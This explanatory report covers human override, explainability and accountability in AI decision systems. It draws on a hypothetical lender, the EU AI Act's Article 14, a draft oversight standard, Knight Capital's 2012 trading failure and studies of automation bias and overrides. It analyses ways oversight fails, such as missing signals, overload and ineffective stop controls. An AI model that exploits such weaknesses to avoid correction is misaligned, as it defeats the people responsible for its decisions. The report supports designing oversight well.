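# Explainability, accountability and human override in the governance of AI decisions

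## The three arrangements and why each needs the others

Banks, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or inform decisions about people, for example by assessing loan applications, reading scans and estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend. These systems make mistakes, sometimes for reasons that even their developers cannot reconstruct. Lawmakers and organisations try to keep such decisions governable through three arrangements. The first is human override, in which a person monitors the system and has the right to overrule it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The second is explainability, the requirement that what the system did be explained. The third is accountability, which establishes who must answer for the result.

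Explainability, accountability and human override depend heavily on one another, though it is easy to treat them as separate matters for different departments. An organisation that has only one or two of them can have much weaker governance than it thinks.

A hypothetical consumer lender uses an AI system that reads 1,000 loan applications a day and recommends granting or refusing each one. The system gets 10% of them wrong, or 100 on a normal day. These errors include recommending refusal for people who would have repaid and recommending loans for people who will default. Credit officers see every recommendation and may override it, but they don't know which 100 are wrong.

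Each officer is a supervisor, a person assigned to watch an AI system's decisions and entitled to intervene in them. A supervisor overrides the system by disregarding, replacing, reversing or stopping what it has decided or is doing. Granting a loan against a recommendation to refuse is an override, and so is switching the system off for the afternoon. An explanation is an account, for a particular person and use, of why the system produced a particular output. "Your debts are too high for your income" may be a good explanation for an applicant but useless to an engineer looking for a fault. Explainability is the degree to which a system can produce such explanations.

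Accountability is harder to define, because people use the word for almost anything they approve of in an institution. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the lender, the actor might be an officer, the head of credit or the company itself, and the forum might be a line manager, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court.

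Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only handing over information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to formally punish anyone. His definition also excludes several practices that are often treated as accountability. A lender that publishes its system's error rate is being transparent, but no particular forum has to be examining the lender. A lender that consults customers before introducing the system is inviting participation, whereas accountability comes after the fact. Head office instructions to officers are a form of control, but they do not involve anyone giving an account of their conduct.

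### Control and knowledge

The reason an officer's accountability depends on having an override button and an explanation goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually acknowledge two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an action, each necessary and the two together sufficient. The control condition is that the person had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting. The knowledge condition, which philosophers call "epistemic", is that the person was suitably aware of what he or she was doing.

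In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem blameworthy. To be blameworthy, he would have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong and what might follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. But if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was itself his fault. A credit officer who never opens the files is in much the same position.

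Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, notes that Aristotle includes the instrument a person is using among the things he can be ignorant of, a detail philosophers tend to skip. A banker who cannot explain why the AI recommends refusing credit is ignorant in this way, and to that extent does not know what he is doing when he refuses. Coeckelbergh also wants explanations for the applicant's sake. People affected by a decision may reasonably ask why it was made, and a banker who cannot tell them has failed them even if the refusal was correct.

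The right to override serves the control condition, explanation serves the knowledge condition, and fair accountability presupposes both. *Owning Decisions* (2024), a paper on AI decision support, likewise holds that blaming or punishing someone who lacked knowledge or control would wrong them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what a supervisor needs in order to reduce risk. They list causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions, and they argue that having the first three amounts to being morally responsible. If that is right, a manager can fairly blame an officer who was in a position to stop a bad refusal but let it through. The debate on autonomous weapons grouped similar requirements under the name "meaningful human control", which Liu and Xu (2025),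 in *Human-controllable AI*, describe as the unity of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility.

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports a disagreement over whether someone must be responsible for harm before they can be accountable for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that people can be accountable for harm they aren't responsible for, such as harm done by their subordinates or their technology. That seems correct for organisations. Bovens notes that courts can turn directly to an organisation without asking which officials met the criteria for responsibility. A lender may therefore owe a wrongly refused applicant an account even if no individual there knew of the error. But it would be unfair to pass the blame down to an officer who lacked knowledge or control. The lender must also be able to produce the account,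 which it can't do if nobody there can find out what happened.

Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of meaningful human control, holds that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps, which are harms for which no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) quotes this view and concedes part of it, but maintains that with decision-support systems it often matters a great deal whether the human could understand why the system made its recommendation. That weaker claim is enough here. An officer can sometimes learn what she needs from a payslip in the file, but with 1,000 applications a day she will not often have time to look.

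### Taking the arrangements away

Suppose first that the lender keeps the override and drops the explanations. The officer sees only the recommendation "refuse" and a button to reverse it. If she reversed 100 recommendations at random, she would on average correct 10 wrong ones and make 90 right ones wrong, raising the day's errors from 100 to 180. A real officer does better than chance because she can read the application and form her own view. But when she disagrees with the system, she cannot find out where its reasoning differs from hers. The system may have detected a pattern of missed payments that she overlooked, or it may have misread the applicant's income. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on factory control rooms and flight decks, describes the same problem. An operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to see how far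 the disagreement goes, unless the computer works by methods and at a speed the operator can follow.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, measured both with 80 students on simulated flight tasks. When an automated aid failed to announce six events, students who had the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students working without one. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and the students obeyed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew that their gauges were always right and the aid was not. They still did better overall than the students without an aid. Bainbridge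 had already identified a structural cause of such errors. Automation takes over the work and leaves people the monitoring, which is the part they do badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade when people don't use them. And the owner installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, who now has what Bainbridge called the impossible task of judging whether it is doing the job well.

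These problems persisted when the machines became AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias varies with the task and the interface, and it can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings they believed came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%; among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. An officer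 with no access to the system's reasons is at risk of both following incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice.

If officers have full explanations but no override, an officer can see that the system has ignored an applicant's second job but cannot stop the refusal. The applicant could still use the explanation to complain, but the officer has become what Sterz and colleagues call a mere observer. An officer with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, is in the same position.

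Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how limiting a supervisor's options affects the supervisor. Their 274 participants watched an autonomous delivery drone run into ten critical situations and had seven seconds to choose an action in each. Some could choose from all six actions, while for others a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. The AI never removed the right action in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to reflect on. Participants left with a single action felt less responsible than all the others, and reported a weaker causal link to the crash and less knowledge of the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six options. So supervisors seem to keep their sense of responsibility even when many of their options are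 removed, provided they still have some real choice.

However, the participants with only one action also made the best decisions. If a system is always right, removing the override improves results but leaves the supervisor with nothing to decide. The lender's system is wrong one time in ten, so disabling the override button would leave all 100 of the day's errors uncorrected.

Accountability without override or explanation is easy to set up by accident. The officer's name appears on every refusal, but she cannot change the recommendation and doesn't know its grounds. She has formal authority to decide but no real authority over what the lender decides. When a refused applicant complains, her manager questions her and may reprimand her. All the elements of Bovens's relation seem to be present, but the only justification she can offer is that the system recommended the refusal. Faas and colleagues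 warn that a supervisor in this position becomes a scapegoat. The lender loses too, because it has questioned someone who can neither identify the fault nor repair it.

Officers can then see the reasons and reverse the outcome, but nobody reviews their overrides. An officer might use that freedom to favour a friend, but she is more likely to stop checking the AI's decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review AI suggestions while extracting emissions figures from company reports. People corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

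Having to answer to someone might do more than money. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used an automated aid checked it more often and made fewer errors. They also reported that accountability imposed by the experiment made no significant difference to the performance of pilots in computerised cockpits, while accountability that the pilots said they had internalised did. But careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable in the first place. So a lender shouldn't expect much from adding a line about accountability to its officers' job descriptions.

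### One file or many hands

The discussion so far has assumed that a decision is made in one place, as it was at a traditional lender. One official read the application, decided, and put the reasons in a file. A superior could read the file, reverse the decision and call the official to account. Control, knowledge and blame all followed the same chain of command. According to Bovens, a court or regulator dealing with such a hierarchy summons the person at the top, who then questions the level below, and so on down the chain.

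In a distributed decision system, several people, models or organisations each contribute a step, and none makes the whole decision. Imagine the lender buys credit histories from a data company and its scoring model from a software firm, a risk committee sets the cut-off score, and an officer confirms the result. The data company has confused an applicant with someone of the same name. The officer can override the recommendation, but she can't correct the record. The explanation on her screen, "three missed payments", accurately describes what the model used and gives her no reason to suspect a mistake.

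If the applicant complains, the forum faces what Bovens and others call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Coeckelbergh adds "many things", since the fault may lie in a component or in the connection between two components, and the people who built them may have left years ago. The lender's manager can still question the officer, who confirmed the refusal and is the only person named in the file.

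## How a supervisory override works, step by step

A credit officer at the lender opens an application that the system recommends refusing. She notices that the file holds payslips from two employers, but the system has counted only one income. With both incomes the applicant can comfortably afford the loan, so she changes "refuse" to "grant". The override takes her four minutes and depends on seven things: a signal that something is wrong, an understanding of what it is, the authority to act, enough time, a working control, a safe state afterwards, and a record. A failure in any one of them can undo the rest.

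### The links

In this case, the second payslip signalled that the recommendation might be wrong. Most wrong recommendations come with no such signal, because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one on the officer's screen. Software can supply signals, for example by flagging applications that differ from the cases it learned from, and applicants can supply them by complaining. Without a signal, the officer will probably confirm the refusal, even if the rest of the override process is well designed.

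How much the officer has to understand depends on what she wants to do. To grant this loan, she must know that the income figure is wrong and roughly by how much. She can switch the whole system off for the afternoon with only good reason to think it is going badly wrong, and the engineers can look for the cause later.

The officer can lose her authority in practice without any change to the rules. She may have every right to grant a loan against the recommendation, but if she must write a page of justification only when she disagrees, she will learn to agree. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work. Requiring the head of credit to countersign has much the same effect if the signature takes three days.

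If five officers share the 1,000 applications over an eight-hour day, they have an average of 2.4 minutes for each one. The override above took four minutes, which left the officer 1.6 minutes less for other people's applications.

The control has to change the actual outcome as well as what the screen shows. If the button updates the case file after another program has already sent the refusal letter, the officer will think she has granted a loan that the applicant thinks was refused. The application also has to be handled safely after the officer rejects the system's answer. If pricing software keeps using the original risk score, it will offer the applicant an interest rate meant for someone likely to default.

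This applicant already has her loan, so the record can only help later ones. Unless the software firm learns that the system overlooks second payslips, every later applicant with two jobs depends on an officer happening to notice the mistake.

A rough calculation shows how the weaknesses combine. If each of the six links other than the record holds in nine cases out of ten, independently of the rest, the officers correct about 53 of the day's 100 errors (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If the officers are so busy that they have enough time in only two cases out of ten, that number falls to about 12. Buying explanations that the officers always understand would then raise it only to about 13. Real links are not independent, and hardly any organisation knows its own percentages. Still, a lender that wants better oversight should find its weakest link before it spends money on the others.

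### Forms of override

A supervisor can replace one of the system's outputs with another, for example by changing "refuse" to "grant". They can also intervene before the system acts, after it has acted, or on the system as a whole.

An approval rule holds each decision until the supervisor agrees, while a veto rule lets the system go ahead unless the supervisor objects in time. The two give the same result when the supervisor is attentive. When she is ill, distracted or overloaded, applications pile up under approval, while under veto all the system's decisions go through, including the wrong ones. Approval therefore suits decisions that can wait and that would do serious harm if they were mistaken. It needs a person for every case, and it is useless where cases come in faster than anyone can read them, because people then approve without reading. A veto takes less labour but works only if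 the supervisor sees the case before the deadline. If the lender pays out within seconds of the system's decision, an officer has no time to object.

To replace an output, the supervisor must know the right answer as well as recognise a wrong one. The officer got the missing figure from the second payslip. If she had only felt that the risk score was odd, she would have had no better number to replace it with, and could at most have disregarded the recommendation and assessed the application from scratch.

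Reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect. Someone must discover the error, the lender must still be able to reach everything the decision has affected, and the act must be reversible. A lender can reverse a refusal, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. Money that a borrower has already spent is harder to recover. Some acts cannot be reversed. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives the example of a device that misreads a patient's blood, leading an AI system to propose the wrong dose of insulin, which the patient injects without a doctor checking it. The insulin cannot be removed, so a doctor's check is useful only before the injection.

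A pause suspends the system with its work intact so it can resume later. It helps a supervisor who suspects a fault but has not found it, provided the work can be delayed safely. Loan applications can wait an hour without much harm, but pausing the system that drives a car in the fast lane of a motorway would be dangerous. A full stop also needs someone or something to take over the work. At the lender, that means enough staff to process applications by hand. An insulin pump that stops with no fallback may be as dangerous as one that gives the wrong dose.

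Pausing and stopping also block good outputs along with bad ones. If the head of credit switches the system off for half of an ordinary day, she prevents about 50 wrong recommendations but loses 450 right ones. That is a poor trade unless something has gone badly wrong, such as a faulty update that makes most recommendations wrong. A single officer sees only a fifth of the applications and may not be able to tell when this has happened, so someone has to monitor the totals across all applications.

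### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes much of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which the law firm Cooley says include those used for credit, employment decisions, education and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If the lender buys its scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Article 14 contains the oversight rules, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026.

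Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider does not meet this duty by telling the customer to assign a supervisor to a system that nobody can understand. Article 14 sets no measure of effectiveness, such as a share of errors that supervisors must catch.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, in particular risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This purpose is narrower than catching mistakes in general. It plainly covers a refusal that discriminates against an applicant, but a loan that loses the lender money is mostly outside it.

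Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the software firm might build the button that reverses a refusal and specify how many files an officer can responsibly handle in a day, though the limit works only if the lender follows it.

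Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that supervisors are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
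- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias is weak protection, since the students in Skitka's flight simulations were aware of it and still mostly followed the faulty aid. AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 14 recommends a stronger measure, a "forced error mode" that tests the judgement of the people who use the system. The lender could add ten recommendations that it knows to be wrong to each day's pile, stop them before they reach any applicant, and count how many the officers reverse. Since nobody knows which of the system's real recommendations are wrong, this is one of the few ways to find out how well the officers are doing. However, the planted errors may be easier to spot than the real ones, in which case the count will overstate how well the officers catch real errors.

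Paragraph 4 covers the signal, the understanding, the control and the safe state. Elsewhere in the Act, logging rules cover the record, and the deployer's duty to appoint competent people covers the supervisor's authority. But Article 14 does not mention how much time a supervisor needs. A lawyer could argue that 2.4 minutes a file is too short to oversee a credit system "effectively", and that seems right, but the argument depends entirely on that one word.

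Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, and they err independently, both will confirm only one in 25. But if they work from the same blurred photograph, or the second can see that the first has already agreed, they will often make the same mistake, and the second check will help much less. The rule applies only when the system identifies someone, so it does not help when the system fails to recognise a person.

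The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### When the rules apply

None of this is binding yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys. The legislators postponed the requirements because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

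The Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when its rules take effect. If the software firm first sells its scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, Article 14 will not apply to it. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that one unit is enough to qualify a whole type and model, so another lender could buy the same unchanged system in 2029 and also fall outside the rule. A firm that retrains its model every few months could lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities are not permanently exempt, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

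The same regulation directs the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit particular requirements for AI in products because other safety law already gives equal or better protection. Article 14 is among the provisions it may limit.

### The draft European standard

Article 14 sets out what supervisors must be able to do, but not how to build a system that lets them do it. Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding legal requirements, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on them. The standard for oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. The British standards body BSI's page on it, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, says it is meant primarily for organisations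 in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will therefore be more directly useful to the software firm than to the lender.

DIN, the German standards body, published its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August 2026. Article 14 puts disregarding, overriding and reversing an output into one phrase. The draft's table of contents gives each its own clause under the functions that a system must offer, and adds a fourth for the transition to a safe state. The separation is sensible, because a system can easily have one function without the others. An officer may be free to ignore a recommendation but have no means of recalling a refusal that the system has already issued. If the final text keeps the four clauses separate, a provider will find it harder to claim that a single control is enough for oversight.

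The draft's part on risk management also deals with timing. Its clauses cover, in order, identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and choosing and documenting the measures. This order suggests first working out what can go wrong, then how quickly somebody would have to react, and only then deciding what kind of oversight to use. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. At the lender, these might mean auditing last week's refusals, looking only at flagged applications, or watching the system all day.

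Another clause is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which implies that for some systems no person can step in quickly enough, whatever the interface. Other clauses cover overload and conflict, testing for automation bias, and the independence of the people who review biometric matches.

DIN gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on prEN 18229-3, when outsiders can comment on the draft. The standard was still unfinished two weeks later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management, had come out that month and that the rest were still under development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists prEN 18229-3 among the unfinished standards.

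The final version could follow quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. If the enquiry on a draft goes well, the European standards bodies publish it without a formal vote and hold the comments over for the next version. A serious flaw found in the oversight draft in September may therefore remain in the first edition. The Commission must review the published standard before the presumption of conformity takes effect.

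### Kill functions and Knight Capital

In algorithmic trading, software decides when and how to send orders to an exchange, and it has long acted too fast for anyone to check each decision. EU law already required a way to stop it before the AI Act existed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires an investment firm to be able, in an emergency, to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. The regulation's term for this is "kill functionality". When asked whether a firm needs a single button that cancels everything, the EU's markets authority, ESMA (2017), answered by describing the required result, which is that the firm can withdraw its orders at once when, for example, an algorithm does not behave as expected.

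The regulation's chapter on *General organisational requirements* also obliges a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the trading algorithms work. At all times, they must either have direct access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does.

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital, which these rules did not cover, had a disaster of the kind they are meant to contain. Knight had left an old, unused function in the router that sent its orders to the market. Advisor.ca, a Canadian financial news site, reports that the firm then installed new code incorrectly in late July. When trading opened on 1 August, certain orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when it had filled an order and so kept sending more. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, from the US markets regulator, the Securities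 and Exchange Commission (SEC), states that while processing 212 small customer orders, the router obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

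An internal system at Knight generated 97 automated emails, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel, and the SEC found that they referred to the router and identified an error before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. Trying to understand the fault then delayed the shutdown. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary for law students, notes that Knight kept sending orders while its technology staff tried to identify and fix the fault. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

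A kill function would have helped Knight only if someone had used it early, because it cancels unexecuted orders but cannot undo completed trades. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held several billion dollars' worth of shares it did not want. If someone had cancelled the orders in the first minute and kept the router from sending more, the firm would probably have avoided most of the loss. The EU rule would have given Knight a way to cancel the orders, but Knight would also have needed a warning and someone willing to stop trading before anyone knew the cause.

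Most of the safeguards the SEC found missing were automatic. Knight had no adequate control just before orders went out, such as a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost at once. Its risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so trading did not stop when the firm exceeded its own capital limits. When a system makes 1,500 decisions a second, people do better to set the limits beforehand, let software enforce them, and decide for themselves when to restart.

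### The technical supervisor in German law

Germany applied a similar idea to driverless vehicles when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The Act allows them in approved operating areas, but each must have a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not steer or have to watch the journey continuously.

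If a lorry blocks the lane, for example, and the vehicle could get past only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data she needs to judge the situation. She may approve a manoeuvre if the data allow her to assess it and it does not endanger other people. Requiring approval before action works on a public road because the vehicle is already stationary while she decides.

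The German statute also covers the other steps. The vehicle must give the supervisor a visible, audible or otherwise perceptible signal when it needs her to approve a manoeuvre or deactivate it, and must leave her enough time to respond. She can deactivate it at any moment. It then enters what the Act calls a minimal-risk condition, stopping in the safest place it can find and switching on its hazard lights. The vehicle's keeper must store data about her interventions, including when she approved a manoeuvre. If the vehicle loses its radio link to the supervisor, it must enter the minimal-risk condition by itself, unlike Knight's router, which carried on until people stopped it.

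The Act also limits the supervisor's power. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter the minimal-risk condition instead. The drafters evidently thought that a remote supervisor watching a screen could misjudge what was in front of the car.

This process depends heavily on the vehicle detecting that it has a problem. If it classifies a closed lane as open and registers no uncertainty, it will not signal the supervisor. She has the authority and the means to stop the vehicle, but the law does not require her to watch the road, so she may have no reason to try.

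## When overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse

An override can work as designed and still replace a right answer with a wrong one. The credit officer who noticed the second payslip improved a decision, but a colleague who grants a loan because the applicant sounds honest on the phone may make one worse. Whether the lender benefits from allowing overrides depends on how many good ones there are for each bad one, and on how much good or harm each does.

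### The condition for a worthwhile override

Six quantities matter:

- the system's error rate, *e*, which is the share of its recommendations that are wrong;
- the catch rate, *d*, which is the share of those wrong recommendations that the officers correct;
- the false override rate, *f*, which is the share of the right recommendations that the officers wrongly change;
- the loss from an error that the officers miss, *L*(missed);
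- the loss from an error that the officers introduce, *L*(introduced);
- the cost of reviewing one application, *c*.

On an average application, the chance that the system is wrong and the officer puts it right is *e* × *d*. The chance that the system is right and the officer spoils its answer is (1 − *e*) × *f*. The right to override is therefore worth having if

*e* × *d* × *L*(missed) > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L*(introduced) + *c*.

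The lender's system gets 10% of its 1,000 daily recommendations wrong. If the officers catch 60% of these errors and wrongly change 5% of the right recommendations, they correct 60 errors and introduce 45, so the number of daily errors falls only from 100 to 85. If they wrongly change 10% of the right recommendations instead, it rises to 130.

If the software firm then improves the system until it gets only 2% wrong, officers who are exactly as good as before will nearly triple the number of errors, because they have few errors left to catch and many more right answers that they could wrongly override.

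| System's errors | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 100 | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 20 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 57 |

If missed and introduced errors are equally harmful and review costs nothing, reviewing every decision helps only when *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, *f* is the share of right answers they wrongly override, and *e* is the system's error rate. With a 10% error rate, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate. With a 2% error rate, it must be more than 49 times as high, so officers who catch 60% of errors must wrongly override less than about 1.2% of right answers. As systems improve, reviewing everything is worthwhile only if reviewers become far better at telling wrong answers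 from right ones.

The lender cannot measure either rate directly, but on the same assumptions the condition is met exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the table's three cases, the shares of overrides that are right are 57%, 40% and 20%. The lender can at least count how many borrowers repaid the loans that officers granted against the system's advice.

Five officers reviewing decisions at €30 an hour cost €1,200 for an eight-hour day, so if they remove 15 errors, each error must cost the lender at least €80 for it to break even. Some errors usually cost more than others. Suppose a good loan earns €300 and a default loses €3,000. To make the lender money, an officer who grants loans against the system's advice must be right more than ten times for every time she is wrong, but an officer who refuses loans against its advice can be wrong nine times out of ten and still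 leave the lender with a profit. This calculation leaves out the harm to the nine applicants wrongly refused. A lender that counts only its own losses will give officers more freedom to refuse loans than to grant them.

### Reviewing fewer cases

The officers could leave fewer errors by reading only the least certain recommendations. Suppose the system can rank its recommendations by certainty, and the 200 least certain contain 70 of the day's 100 errors. Officers with the same 60% catch rate and 5% false override rate would correct 42 of these errors and introduce six or seven new ones. That would leave 64.5 errors on average, compared with 85 when they read everything.

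The improvement comes from the higher share of wrong recommendations among the cases the officers review. In the uncertain pile, 35% of recommendations are wrong, so overrides correct more errors than they introduce if the catch rate is more than about twice the false override rate. Among the other 800 cases, fewer than 4% are wrong, and the catch rate would have to be about 26 times the false override rate. If the officers also read those 800, they would correct 18 errors and introduce about 38. Reading only the 200 uncertain files also gives the five officers 12 minutes for each instead of 2.4, which may well raise their catch rate.

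The number of cases sent to officers for review has to shrink as the system improves. Suppose a better system makes 20 errors, 14 of them among its 200 least certain cases. If the same officers reviewed those 200 cases, the final decisions would contain about 21 errors, one more than the system made alone.

Selective review works only if the system's wrong recommendations tend to have low confidence scores. In the example, 30 errors are among the high-confidence recommendations, which no officer sees. If the system matches an applicant to the record of someone with the same name, the recommendation may have a very high score because that person's record is clear. The lender should also give officers a small random sample of the high-confidence recommendations, if only to estimate how many are wrong.

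Ranking by certainty also doesn't account for whether the officer would do any better. "Learning to defer" methods train the system to choose which cases it hands over. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes one that accounts for both the model's accuracy and the person's. A typical method trains on past cases for which developers know both the right answer and what a person decided. The system incurs a penalty for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over, often with an added penalty for using the person's time. It learns to hand over the cases where the person's expected loss is lower than its own.

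Assigning each case to whichever of the system or the loan officers is less likely to be wrong can give very different results from sending officers the cases the system is least certain about. If the system is wrong on 30% of applications from people with irregular incomes but officers are wrong on 40%, the system should decide them. If it is wrong on only 8% of applications with two payslips but officers are wrong on 2%, officers should decide those. These error rates are hard to estimate because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a system trained on last year's officers may misjudge this year's.

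### Overrides in retail

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a company selling car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profit overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need the part.

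At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, algorithms set prices and managers can discount further. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked some of the managers' discounts without telling them. In the first experiment, they ranked the discounts by comparing the profit margins the company forecast at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and worked with the half that looked worst. Blocking discounts in this group for 15 days raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237% from what must have been a low base.

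The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every discount in the treatment group. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the half of the discounts with higher predicted quality reduced profit. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm could not detect, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adjust to each market.

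A company can therefore screen overrides as well as recommendations. Zalando's forecasts were good enough to identify many of the bad discounts before they took effect. The lender could similarly let most overrides through and ask a second officer to review those that resemble past mistakes. But the screening model may miss the same things as the system the officer is trying to correct, so letting the software reject her override outright would be unwise.

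### Two studies of bail decisions

The best-known evidence against overrides comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases in which 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial between 2016 and 2020. The judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored these risks and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

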